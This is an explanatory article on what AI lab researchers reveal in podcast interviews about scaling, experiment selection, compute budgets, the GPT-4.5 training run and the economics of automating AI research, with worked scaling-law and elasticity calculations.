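# What AI lab researchers reveal about scaling in long podcast interviews

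## What are these interviews, and what could they reveal?

Since 2024, researchers at the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have given long podcast interviews about how they work. On 28 March 2024, the Dwarkesh Podcast released one that runs a little over three hours, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. About forty minutes in, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Douglas, then on Google's Gemini team, for "a day in the life of Sholto".

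Douglas said he had mostly worked on inference (running a finished model to produce output) and on making it fast. When he worked on the model itself, he would repeatedly come up with an idea, try it at several sizes, and work out what went wrong. He thought most people would be surprised by how much of the effort goes into that last step. Technical papers have no natural place for this kind of detail, though none of it sounds secret.

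### The programmes and their guests

Patel is an interviewer, not a researcher. In *AMA*, an episode he recorded for the launch of *The Scaling Era*, his book of interview extracts, he said he spends one to two weeks on each guest, reading everything the person has written and asking other people about the work. Douglas and Bricken are also his friends, and he credited a group chat with them and a few others for many of the ideas he raises in interviews. After the 2024 episode, he said, several listeners wrote blog posts and flashcards to explain terms the speakers had gone over too quickly.

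Trenton Bricken worked at Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. He and Douglas returned on 22 May 2025 for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). By then Douglas had also moved to Anthropic, where he worked on reinforcement learning. Patel also interviews chief executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but they speak for a company as well as a laboratory.

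Soon after OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, three of the people who built it appeared on Training Data, a podcast run by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, in the episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown had previously researched poker-playing programs. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. Akkaya had been there for five and a half years and had started on the robotics team.

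Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models outside the big labs, hosts Interconnects. In the summer of 2025 he interviewed Ross Taylor for *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*. Taylor had led the language model Galactica at Meta and worked on reasoning for Meta's Llama models, and was by then building a startup. He can speak more freely about Meta than a current employee can, but he no longer works there. Latent Space, a podcast for engineers who build products on language models, has also hosted lab researchers.

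### How a lab trains a model

The guests assume a fair amount of background knowledge. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. Bricken described this process to Patel in 2025 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability.

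The usual score is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a 1% probability scores 4.6 on it, and one that gave it 50% scores 0.7. Every token in the text yields a score, which is why Bricken called the signal dense.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or right. For years the main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Douglas objected that people are bad judges of which answer is better and tend, for instance, to favour long ones.

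Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RL) replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The model attempts a maths problem or writes a piece of code, a program compares the answer with the known one or runs the unit tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. The signal is sparse, which Bricken compared to hearing only whether you won the chess game. The model also has to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to strengthen. Pre-training makes those occasional successes likely.

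A reasoning model is one that a lab has trained, largely by RL, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 is the recurring example in the podcasts. Brown gave Sequoia Capital two cases to show when the extra steps help. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can think about it for two years and get no closer. A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, so more time trying possibilities helps. He called the difference a generator-verifier gap, and added that other people define reasoning in other ways. The extra steps use compute (processing power) each time someone uses the model, so a lab can now improve performance by using more compute after training as well as during it.

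Labs can't tune a very large model by trial and error at full size, because each attempt costs too much. They train small models first and extrapolate. The curve they fit is a scaling law, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a standard one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute spent on training and L is the final loss. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. If b were −0.05 (a made-up value), ten times more compute would cut that term by about 11%. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, and the prediction was very close.

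It also tried to forecast a skill, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would pass problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. This mostly worked too, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

### What the labs stopped publishing

OpenAI disclosed little beyond the formula. It did not give the fitted values of a, b and c, and it set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the graph so that readers could not see the real amount. In the report, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against openness. Three years earlier,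 in the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI had published the number of parameters (175 billion), the mix of training text and the number of training tokens.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a scorecard for GPT-4, gives the model zero on disclosure of training data size and cites a sentence from OpenAI as the justification.

The wider trend in disclosure is harder to measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. But the size of the drop shouldn't carry much weight, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators before the 2025 edition and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from information that companies released for the index itself.

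Two other findings are more reliable. Training data and training compute, the two main inputs to a model, were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Some companies also disclosed less than before when asked the same question. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported its training compute as 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, but in 2025 it did not give a figure.

Meanwhile, the people who run the training kept giving podcast interviews, which is the main reason outsiders began to treat them as a source.

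Labs divide their compute among three main uses: experiments, the big training run that produces the next model, and serving customers. Patel sketched this division in a March 2024 interview, and Douglas confirmed it. Douglas said that every pre-training team has to decide how much compute to use for research and how much for scaling up the best thing it has found so far, but he gave no figures.

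The figures came later, mostly from financial documents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, used press reports on documents shown to investors to estimate OpenAI's spending in 2024. It estimated about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for serving users. The $5 billion rests partly on a guess about how OpenAI spreads research costs over several years, and the investor documents included projections for the last quarter.

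Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI. For two Chinese companies that had just listed in Hong Kong, they estimate 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest went to experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

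Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026. It had spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that at most 27% went on serving customers, down from as much as 44% a year before, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its models. Spending figures like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

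Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic did not disclose how it decides on the split. To learn that, an outsider still has to ask someone who has helped make such decisions.

### Secrets and know-how

Some of what an outsider would like to learn is confidential and some is hard to put into words, and the two are easy to confuse.

Discussions of knowledge that is hard to put into words usually start with Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example was that most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. The sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea to laboratories. In the early 1970s he studied physicists trying to copy a new type of laser, and he found nobody who had got one working from published papers alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with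 people who already had a working laser.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins later broadened "tacit" to include, in a weak sense, things that people could write down but choose to conceal. For reading interviews, it is more useful to limit tacit knowledge to know-how that practitioners use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. This excludes facts that people are merely not allowed to share, which are confidential.

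GPT-4's parameter count is confidential, but an employee could leak it in a text message. Judging which of many ideas should get the next block of chips is a skill that even a willing employee couldn't leak in the ordinary sense. Douglas told Patel that he and his colleagues have "headcanon for why certain things work", but no exact science. People can pass the skill on by changing jobs, as Douglas did between his two interviews, or by sitting next to each other for months. An interview gives the listener a useful description of the skill, but not the skill itself.

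Interviews can also reveal failures that are neither secret nor hard to describe, but that labs have little reason to publish. Patel suggested that behind every smooth curve in a technical report are many runs that went flat, and Douglas agreed at once.

When a question does touch something confidential, the guests tend to avoid answering it directly. Douglas had worked on Gemini's ability to take in a million tokens at a time. When Patel asked whether Google had found a way to avoid the heavy computation this requires or was simply doing it, he replied "who knows what Google is doing" and moved on to general points about how that computation grows. In 2025 he explained to Patel how labs weigh spending on human guidance for RL against spending on compute, but said he couldn't really talk about the exact balance they choose. At Sequoia Capital, the host Pat Grady acknowledged that the guests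 could say only so much in public before he asked how o1 works. Akkaya answered that OpenAI trains it with RL to think. What the guests avoid is mildly informative, since it probably shows which information the labs consider valuable.

### Four kinds of remark

What a listener can do with a remark depends on what sort of remark it is. Four sorts turn up again and again:

- A disclosed fact is something specific about a system or a company that a document or a colleague could confirm. Lightman said that a model trained with the o1 method beat every special-purpose maths system his team had built.
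- A description of practice concerns how people work. Douglas said that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is cutting them down.
- An offhand estimate is a number that the speaker comes up with on the spot. Douglas guessed that with ten times more compute the Gemini programme would go "maybe five times faster".
- A prediction can turn out right or wrong by some date. In May 2025 Douglas expected that within a year software agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer.

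The speaker's position also matters when sorting claims. Douglas made two remarks about OpenAI that sound like disclosures, but he was working at other labs. While at Google, he said that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, writes mostly in a notebook program and leaves the production code to someone else, though he noted that he had only heard this. A year later, at Anthropic, he said that OpenAI had used ten times more compute for o3 than for o1, repeating a figure from OpenAI's own blog post.

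## How do lab researchers say experiments are chosen and scaled up?

Douglas gave his fullest account of this in the March 2024 interview, after Patel pressed him on what happens between noticing a weakness in a model and fixing it.

Experiments usually start from a problem. Douglas told Patel that good researchers work backwards from a few large, known weaknesses in current models, and that each increase in scale reveals new faults, which determine much of the work for the next increase. There are always more possible fixes than a team can test, so someone has to choose which to try. The researcher then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. If the change helps, they repeat the test at progressively larger sizes and check whether the results fall on a smooth curve. If it doesn't, they have to work out whether the idea is wrong or whether they implemented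 it badly. Before the next big model is trained, someone has to decide whether to include the change.

Douglas thought the most complex part was probably diagnosis, which means guessing why something happened, then devising and running an experiment to test the guess. Bricken gave an example from interpretability, where his team sometimes amplifies one feature inside a model very strongly to see how the output changes. The result can depend on whether the researcher has allowed for layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network. When something looks off, he said, you have to list every possible cause and work through the list slowly.

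Some of this had already appeared in print as advice. In his 2020 essay *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman recommended starting from a goal rather than an idea.

### Google's account, with numbers

The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, recorded in December 2024 and released in February 2025, covers the same ground in more detail. Dean is Google's chief scientist, and Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They co-lead Gemini, so they speak for the company as well as the lab.

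Dean said researchers test many ideas at small scale, try the ones that work at medium scale, and take the survivors into larger experiments. They then add a batch of the successful ideas to the recipe for the next model. Most ideas fail early. Shazeer said, half joking, that an idea a brilliant researcher feels certain about has a 2% chance of working.

Dean also said that it helps to have a version of the problem at a thousandth of full scale and to vet 100,000 ideas on it. The compute this would take depends on what he meant by scale. If each test used a thousandth of the compute of the full run, 100,000 tests would use as much as a hundred full runs, which is implausible. But training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text. A model a thousandth of the size, trained on a thousandth of the text, needs only about a millionth of the compute, so all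 100,000 tests would use about a tenth of the compute of one full run. The second reading makes his number at least conceivable, though he was describing what would be useful, not what Google does.

Shazeer said everyone seems to want to run their experiment at maximum scale, which he called a human problem. His ideal is to wake up with an idea, write the code that day and have first results by the evening. Dean added that this requires experiments that take an hour or two rather than two weeks.

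The changes that pass on their own then have to work together. Shazeer said they fail to "50% of the time". Dean explained that two changes that look independent can still interfere with each other, for example a better way of handling video and a different way of updating the model's parameters. Nobody can check every combination, because ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the option of using none, and the results that matter are at large scale, where each test is expensive. So the team bundles together what looks good, runs it, and tries to find which change is responsible if the result disappoints. The choice is also partly political, since every researcher would like their own invention included, while each addition makes the system more complicated and riskier.

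The closest thing in print to this record of failure is probably *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google, including Shazeer. They tested many published modifications to the transformer in a shared codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference.

### Why a small gain can become a loss

Douglas said changes that help at smaller scales can hurt at larger ones, which is a stronger claim than that most ideas fail. The scaling law in the GPT-4 report, L(C) = aC^b + c, shows one way this can happen.

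Take two recipes with the same c, so that only the first term matters, and count compute in multiples of the smallest test. Under the old recipe the term is C^−0.05. Under the new one it is 0.95 × C^−0.045. (These values are made up.)

| Compute | Old recipe | New recipe | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 5.0% better |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.696 | 1.7% better |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 1.8% worse |

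The new recipe starts ahead because of its smaller multiplier, but its loss falls more slowly, and the old recipe overtakes it at about 28,500 times the size of the smallest test. A team that stopped testing at a thousand times that size would adopt a change that makes the big model worse. Researchers test at several sizes to see whether the margin is shrinking. But results vary from run to run, so a difference in slope this small is easy to miss.

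Yi Tay and colleagues at Google published evidence for this in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), two years before Douglas's interview. They trained ten network designs at a range of sizes and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another.

A trend can also break without any warning in the small runs. Douglas said you never actually know whether it will hold. Shazeer said more things can go wrong at larger scale, and you don't always know which one is responsible. The team may have stored some numbers with too little precision, or the data may be bad. Dean suggested that a single faulty machine might keep flipping the same bit. Neural networks tolerate so much noise that any of these problems may make the model only slightly worse, so nobody notices. Some bugs even improve the model, and the team discovers something by accident.

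A published scaling curve therefore doesn't show that any reasonable design will scale as smoothly. OpenAI fitted the curve in the GPT-4 report to smaller models that it had trained with the same method as GPT-4, so the chart leaves out the methods it abandoned. Douglas said that curves for abandoned methods go off in different directions and tail off. The smoothness in the report is real, but OpenAI chose GPT-4's method partly because it scaled smoothly.

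### Speed, priorities and people

Douglas said that by far the best researchers he had seen could all try experiments very fast at small scale. "Cycle time separates people," he said. Speed matters when the odds are as poor as Shazeer's. At a 2% success rate, a researcher needs fifty attempts on average to find something that works, which takes ten weeks at one attempt per working day and nearly two years at one every two weeks.

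Running experiments quickly doesn't help much if they test the wrong things, and both Douglas and Bricken talked about "ruthless" prioritisation. Douglas said it matters because so much of the field's early theory has broken down. He recommended favouring simple explanations and being willing to drop a favourite method. He said that people from a particular academic background tend to apply its tools to every problem, while the best people borrow from reinforcement learning, optimisation theory and computer systems engineering.

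Patel wondered whether AI agents that wrote code would dramatically speed up the best researchers. Douglas asked why, in that case, labs couldn't simply hire hundreds or thousands more people, since there are plenty of capable engineers and Google alone employed roughly 180,000 to 200,000 people. He said the Gemini team was held back less by engineering work than by compute for experiments and by research taste, the ability to judge in advance which experiments are worth running. More people would still help, but he described using Google's engineers on Gemini as a very complex organisational problem. A codebase that many people can work in at once is also harder to change than one person's notebook.

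Bricken immediately limited this claim about the bottleneck to Gemini. His interpretability team badly wanted more engineers. So when a lab researcher names a bottleneck, it matters a good deal which team they are on.

Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because they spend time learning the work and coordinating with each other. At an AI lab, each new researcher also wants a share of the chips.

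Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pre-training for Gemini 3, had to coordinate 150 to 200 people. In TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a summary of his late 2025 interview on the MAD Podcast, he describes research taste largely as avoiding complexity. A change that brings a small gain but complicates the system makes work harder for all the other researchers, and a small experiment run by one person won't show that effect.

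### Why labs keep making large runs

Patel thought that labs should take some compute from the big training runs if it was so scarce for experiments. Douglas gave two reasons to keep doing the big runs.

Lab researchers say that large models have properties small ones lack, and that they need to see those properties. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had already argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a large model's overall loss is predictable while its specific abilities often are not.

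Bricken had raised a good objection to this earlier in the same interview. He cited work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how they are scored. If an answer counts as correct only when the model gets five tokens right in a row, a model that gets each token right half the time passes about 3% of the tests, and one that gets each token right 90% of the time passes about 59%. The underlying skill may have improved steadily, and a smoother measure would have shown it in much smaller models.

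Douglas's other reason avoids the objection because it concerns the loss curve itself. A team that only runs small experiments can keep finding changes that make training more efficient without realizing that, together, they stop working at scale. Occasional big runs let the team check whether the accumulated changes still work.

Shazeer described the largest runs as "N = 1", meaning a sample of one, which makes them poor experiments by ordinary scientific standards. Nobody can afford to train a second full-size model without the change being tested, so the team puts a lot of clever people in a room to study the run and argue about why it is or isn't working.

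### The GPT-4.5 run

OpenAI publicly described one such run in unusual detail in April 2025, two months after releasing GPT-4.5. In a recorded conversation, chief executive Sam Altman questioned three people who had worked on the model: Alex Paino, Daniel Selsam and Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect. Glenn Lockwood, an infrastructure specialist, published extracts with his own comments as *GPT 4.5*, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* contains machine-generated notes with further quotations. In both, it is sometimes unclear which team member is speaking.

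By OpenAI's convention, each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a step is tenfold. The project began about two years before the conversation, when the team knew a big new cluster of chips was coming. They prepared for roughly a year before training started. They made several very large trial runs to find problems early and checked whether the benefit of each new feature persisted as the models grew. The final run needed more chips than one cluster held, so they had to spread it over several. One team member said it took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

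They still launched with many unresolved problems, which they said was normal, since waiting to resolve them all would delay a run unreasonably. Hardware failures were frequent at first and dropped once the team understood the new machines. Tootoonchian recalled that their tracker at one point showed an estimated time to completion of about two years. The estimate fell as they fixed problems during the run.

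The strangest problem was a bug that crashed the run perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps, which is rare enough to ignore. The team also had several other faults with seemingly unrelated symptoms. They voted on the likely cause, and the correct explanation got the fewest votes. It was an error in an ordinary summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library they used for training, in code that most users never run. Fixing that one line cleared up all the outstanding faults.

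Much of the daily work consisted of watching loss curves. A team member said that about half the time the run looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, and that if this had happened less often, they wouldn't have been looking closely enough. The job was also compared to reading tea leaves. This is another example of the "imperfect information" Douglas described, but at this scale a mistaken decision to stop or continue costs far more.

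Some components also scaled differently than the team had expected, even after a year of checking. The team did not name the components, but this is still better evidence for Douglas's warning than his own general statement, because the team had tried hard to prevent such surprises.

Accounts of failing hardware had appeared in print before. When Meta released its OPT-175B model in 2022, it also published the engineers' logbook, and the accompanying paper reported at least 35 manual restarts in two months. In its first Gemini report (2023), Google said it expected silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without any error message, to affect training every week or two. The detail that impressed Lockwood most was the team's remark that their best test of a model was its loss on OpenAI's internal code, which they could be sure was not in the training data. OpenAI had used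 the same test for the prediction in its GPT-4 report two years earlier.

### Compute or data?

One member of the team said that OpenAI's research had largely taken place in a "compute-constrained environment" until around GPT-4. From GPT-4.5 onwards, it was "much more data bound" for some kinds of data.

The reason goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually known as the Chinchilla paper, in which Jordan Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Since compute is roughly their product, ten times more compute calls for about 3.2 times more text (the square root of ten), and a whole step in the GPT series calls for ten times more text. The supply of good human writing can't grow that fast, though the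 supply of chips can for a while.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI had already warned about this in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), which projected that high-quality text might run out before 2026. They later postponed that date. The GPT-4.5 team added that the limit had begun to constrain a lab.

This is consistent with Douglas's statement a year earlier that labs were short of compute, because he was talking about experiments. A lab can have more chips than it can use to train one giant model on the text it has, and still turn down hundreds of small experiments because it doesn't have enough chips to run them all.

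A shortage of data doesn't stop progress at a fixed point. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text. The GPT-4.5 team hoped to improve data efficiency, or how much a model learns from each piece of text. They expected to combine gains of 10% here and 20% there, as the field had done with compute efficiency for decades. Ten gains of 15% would multiply to a factor of four, slightly more than the increase in data that a tenfold increase in compute requires. It's uncertain whether that many gains exist, and whether they would stack any better than Gemini's, half of which don't.

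At a question-and-answer session with members of the Gemini team in late 2025, one speaker said he wasn't fully convinced that data was running out, since Gemini used only part of the available video. The source is an attendee's notes on gdymind.notion.site, so these are paraphrases. According to the notes, a lot of time also went into filtering out text that weaker models have put on the internet, and Gemini 3 was the product of many separate gains of a few percent each.

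### Do bigger pre-training runs still pay?

OpenAI's executives presented GPT-4.5 as an answer to people who doubted scaling. Kantrowitz (2025) reported on the day of the release that chief research officer Mark Chen called it "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, more cautiously described pre-training and reasoning as two approaches that would complement each other. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) argued instead that bigger-is-better pre-training faced enormous costs, a shrinking supply of good data and diminishing returns.

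Lockwood went further and called the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. I don't think the evidence supports that, taken literally.

Scaling laws predict loss, and the GPT-4.5 team said that the loss had again been predictable. But no scaling law predicts how much a given drop in loss will help users. The team could only say that lower loss brings more intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", such as common sense and a feel for nuance.

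Although the run succeeded as a test of the scaling curve, GPT-4.5 failed as a product. By Lockwood's figures, it cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. The team was pleased that people liked it more than expected. But days after the conversation came out, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, saying the newer GPT-4.1 did similar or better work for much less money.

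Douglas had expected something like this. In 2024 he told Patel that each further tenfold increase in compute seemed to bring more reliability, while reasoning improved less than proportionally. He didn't want listeners to find this gloomy, since smaller jumps would still lead to very capable agents.

A model that is too expensive to sell can still be useful inside the lab for distillation, in which a small model learns from the probabilities a large model assigns to all possible next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Dean described the method in 2015. In May 2026, one of the Gemini co-leads said in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that each new generation of Flash, Google's smaller model, tends to beat the previous generation of Pro, the larger one, and that the recipe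 is still close to the original paper's.

Another co-lead said that current models aren't much bigger than those of three or four years ago and still have an enormous amount of unused capacity. This is consistent with large training runs still being useful, because a lab can train a model of the same size on far more text or distil it from a much larger model that nobody outside the lab sees.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

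The executive Ilya Sutskever made the best-known case against relying on more pre-training. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs a startup, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, but with big computers.

Sutskever argued that scaling had appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money, since they knew roughly what they would get from more compute and data. But data is finite, a point he had also made at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, when he said that pre-training as we know it would end because there is only one internet. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and he thought the deeper problem was that models generalise far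 worse than people. He also pointed out that important ideas, including the transformer, have not needed the largest computers. He was right about the transformer, which its inventors trained on a single machine with eight chips.

His startup has far less compute than Google or OpenAI, so he has an interest in ideas mattering more than compute, while Google's researchers have an interest in compute mattering more. Google released Gemini 3 a week before his interview, and Vinyals, a Gemini co-lead, credited the improvement to better pre-training and post-training and wrote that there were no walls in sight.

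These positions are closer than they sound, because Google's researchers didn't attribute their progress to size alone. Dean had told the Dwarkesh Podcast a year earlier that better algorithms, architecture and data contributed as much as hardware and scale from one generation to the next, and perhaps more, and by that description the age of research never stopped. The researchers disagree mainly about whether many small improvements to the existing recipe will be enough. Douglas thought so in 2024, when he agreed with Patel that progress would come from a growing number of researchers finding small gains that add up. Sutskever thinks something basic about how models learn is missing.

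Some people with long pre-training experience take a middle position. Aakanksha Chowdhery led pre-training for PaLM, Google's main language model before Gemini, and worked on the early Gemini models before moving to the startup Reflection. In TWIML AI's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025), she argues that labs should change pre-training itself, including its objective, data and attention mechanism, because predicting the next token prepares models poorly for work that takes many steps.

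In 2026, one Gemini co-lead said they had expected more progress by then on models that keep learning after training. Another estimated that people learn a thousand times more efficiently than language models, since a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime and a model trains on trillions. A colleague objected that evolution had already "pre-trained" us. The reply was that our genetic source code is quite small. Dean, if the transcript has the right speaker, answered that we have gigabytes of it.

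## What follows from "five times faster with ten times more compute"?

After Douglas said that a shortage of compute for experiments was holding Gemini back, Patel asked how much more effective a researcher Douglas would be with ten times as many H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time. Douglas replied that the Gemini programme "would probably be maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". He also hedged the estimate with "I think" and "or something like that".

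Douglas also answered about a whole programme, although Patel had asked about one researcher and about compute for experiments. He didn't say whether all the new chips would go to experiments or what exactly would be faster. To use his remark in a calculation, we have to read it as a claim that the same staff, with ten times the chips, would improve the models at five times the current rate.

Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5. An output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that this is the slope of output against input on a graph with logarithmic axes. For a jump as large as the one Douglas described, the slope is

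log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.70

Patel seems to have divided five by ten. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean that ten times more compute made Gemini about 3.2 times faster (the square root of ten), so his figure understates what Douglas said. But Douglas's guess is too rough for the second decimal place to mean much. The elasticity would be 0.60 if he had said four times and 0.78 if he had said six.

Lab budgets offer a rough check. A lab that wants the most progress for its money should shift money between chips and salaries until the last dollar spent on each brings the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity, as long as doubling every input doubles the output. By that rule, an elasticity of 0.70 means compute takes up about 70% of a research budget. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of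 the cost of training models, which leaves about two thirds for everything else, mostly compute. The match could be luck, because if chips are scarce, a lab can't buy as many as it wants and will spend less on them than the rule implies.

### Ten times more researchers

Douglas's number doesn't cover the case where Gemini has the same chips and ten times more researchers, even though a team that is short of compute presumably has enough people. This case matters for forecasts because a lab with AI systems that can do research could copy those systems much faster than anyone can build chips.

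Economists usually describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, K is compute and L is labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of research speed to compute at today's mix of inputs. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If researchers' pay rises by one percent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent.

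When ρ is below zero, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the gain from adding more of the other. When ρ is above zero, they are substitutes. At zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. The formula has constant returns, so ten times more of both inputs always gives ten times the speed.

If ρ = −0.2, compute and labour are mild complements. Douglas's remark means that Y is 5 when K is 10 and L is 1. Since 5^−0.2 is 0.725 and 10^−0.2 is 0.631, the formula becomes 0.725 = 0.631α + (1 − α), which gives α = 0.746. If compute instead stays at 1 and labour rises to 10, the bracket is 0.746 + 0.254 × 0.631 = 0.906, and raising that to the power −5 gives a speed of 1.64. As labour, human or machine, grows without limit, L^−0.2 approaches zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 0.746^−5, or about 4.3.

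Other values of ρ fit the remark just as well:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | α | Speed with ten times more labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 0.70 | 2.0 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 4.2 | no ceiling |

In the Cobb-Douglas calculation, ten times more of everything gives ten times the speed. Compute accounts for a factor of five, which leaves a factor of two for labour.

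All three rows are consistent with what Douglas said, because he estimated the effect of more compute, and that doesn't determine how far labour can replace compute. Someone who accepts his number can still believe that adding very many AI researchers would speed up research barely at all or without limit.

The calculation also assumes constant returns. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, so ten times more people and chips may give less than ten times the speed. If the speedup were only sixfold, the Cobb-Douglas figure for labour would drop from 2.0 to 1.2.

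A couple of minutes later, Douglas told Patel that more compute is a "necessary component" if AI is to speed up algorithmic progress meaningfully. That fits the other two rows but fits badly with the last one, where a lab could in principle make progress with no compute at all.

### How Inference Magazine used the remark

In January 2025, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argued that automating AI research would speed it up less than people in San Francisco expected. Few public sources discuss automation inside frontier labs, and the article acknowledged basing "most of this analysis" on Patel's interview with Douglas and Bricken. It quoted the sentence about Gemini in full twice, but the third time it dropped the hedges and stated that ten times more compute "means" five times more progress.

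The argument starts from the claim that labs are short of compute for experiments, not researchers. An early AI researcher that codes faster than people but has worse ideas would then help only a little, because writing code is a small part of the job. Inference Magazine quoted Douglas again here, on how little of his work consists of producing thousands of lines of code. A better AI researcher would still need chips that could otherwise run experiments. So if its ideas are no better than the best people's, the lab should run no copies of it.

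Another argument doesn't depend on Douglas. A chief scientist with idle chips should hire more people until the chips are busy, because salaries cost far less than clusters, so a well-run lab will always be short of compute. This is reasonable, but a lab that balances its spending well should want more of both inputs, so wanting more chips doesn't show that extra researchers would be useless. A commenter at Inference Magazine replied that OpenAI seemed to spend about as much on salaries as on compute for experiments, and that it was ahead of Google with less compute, possibly because its researchers were better.

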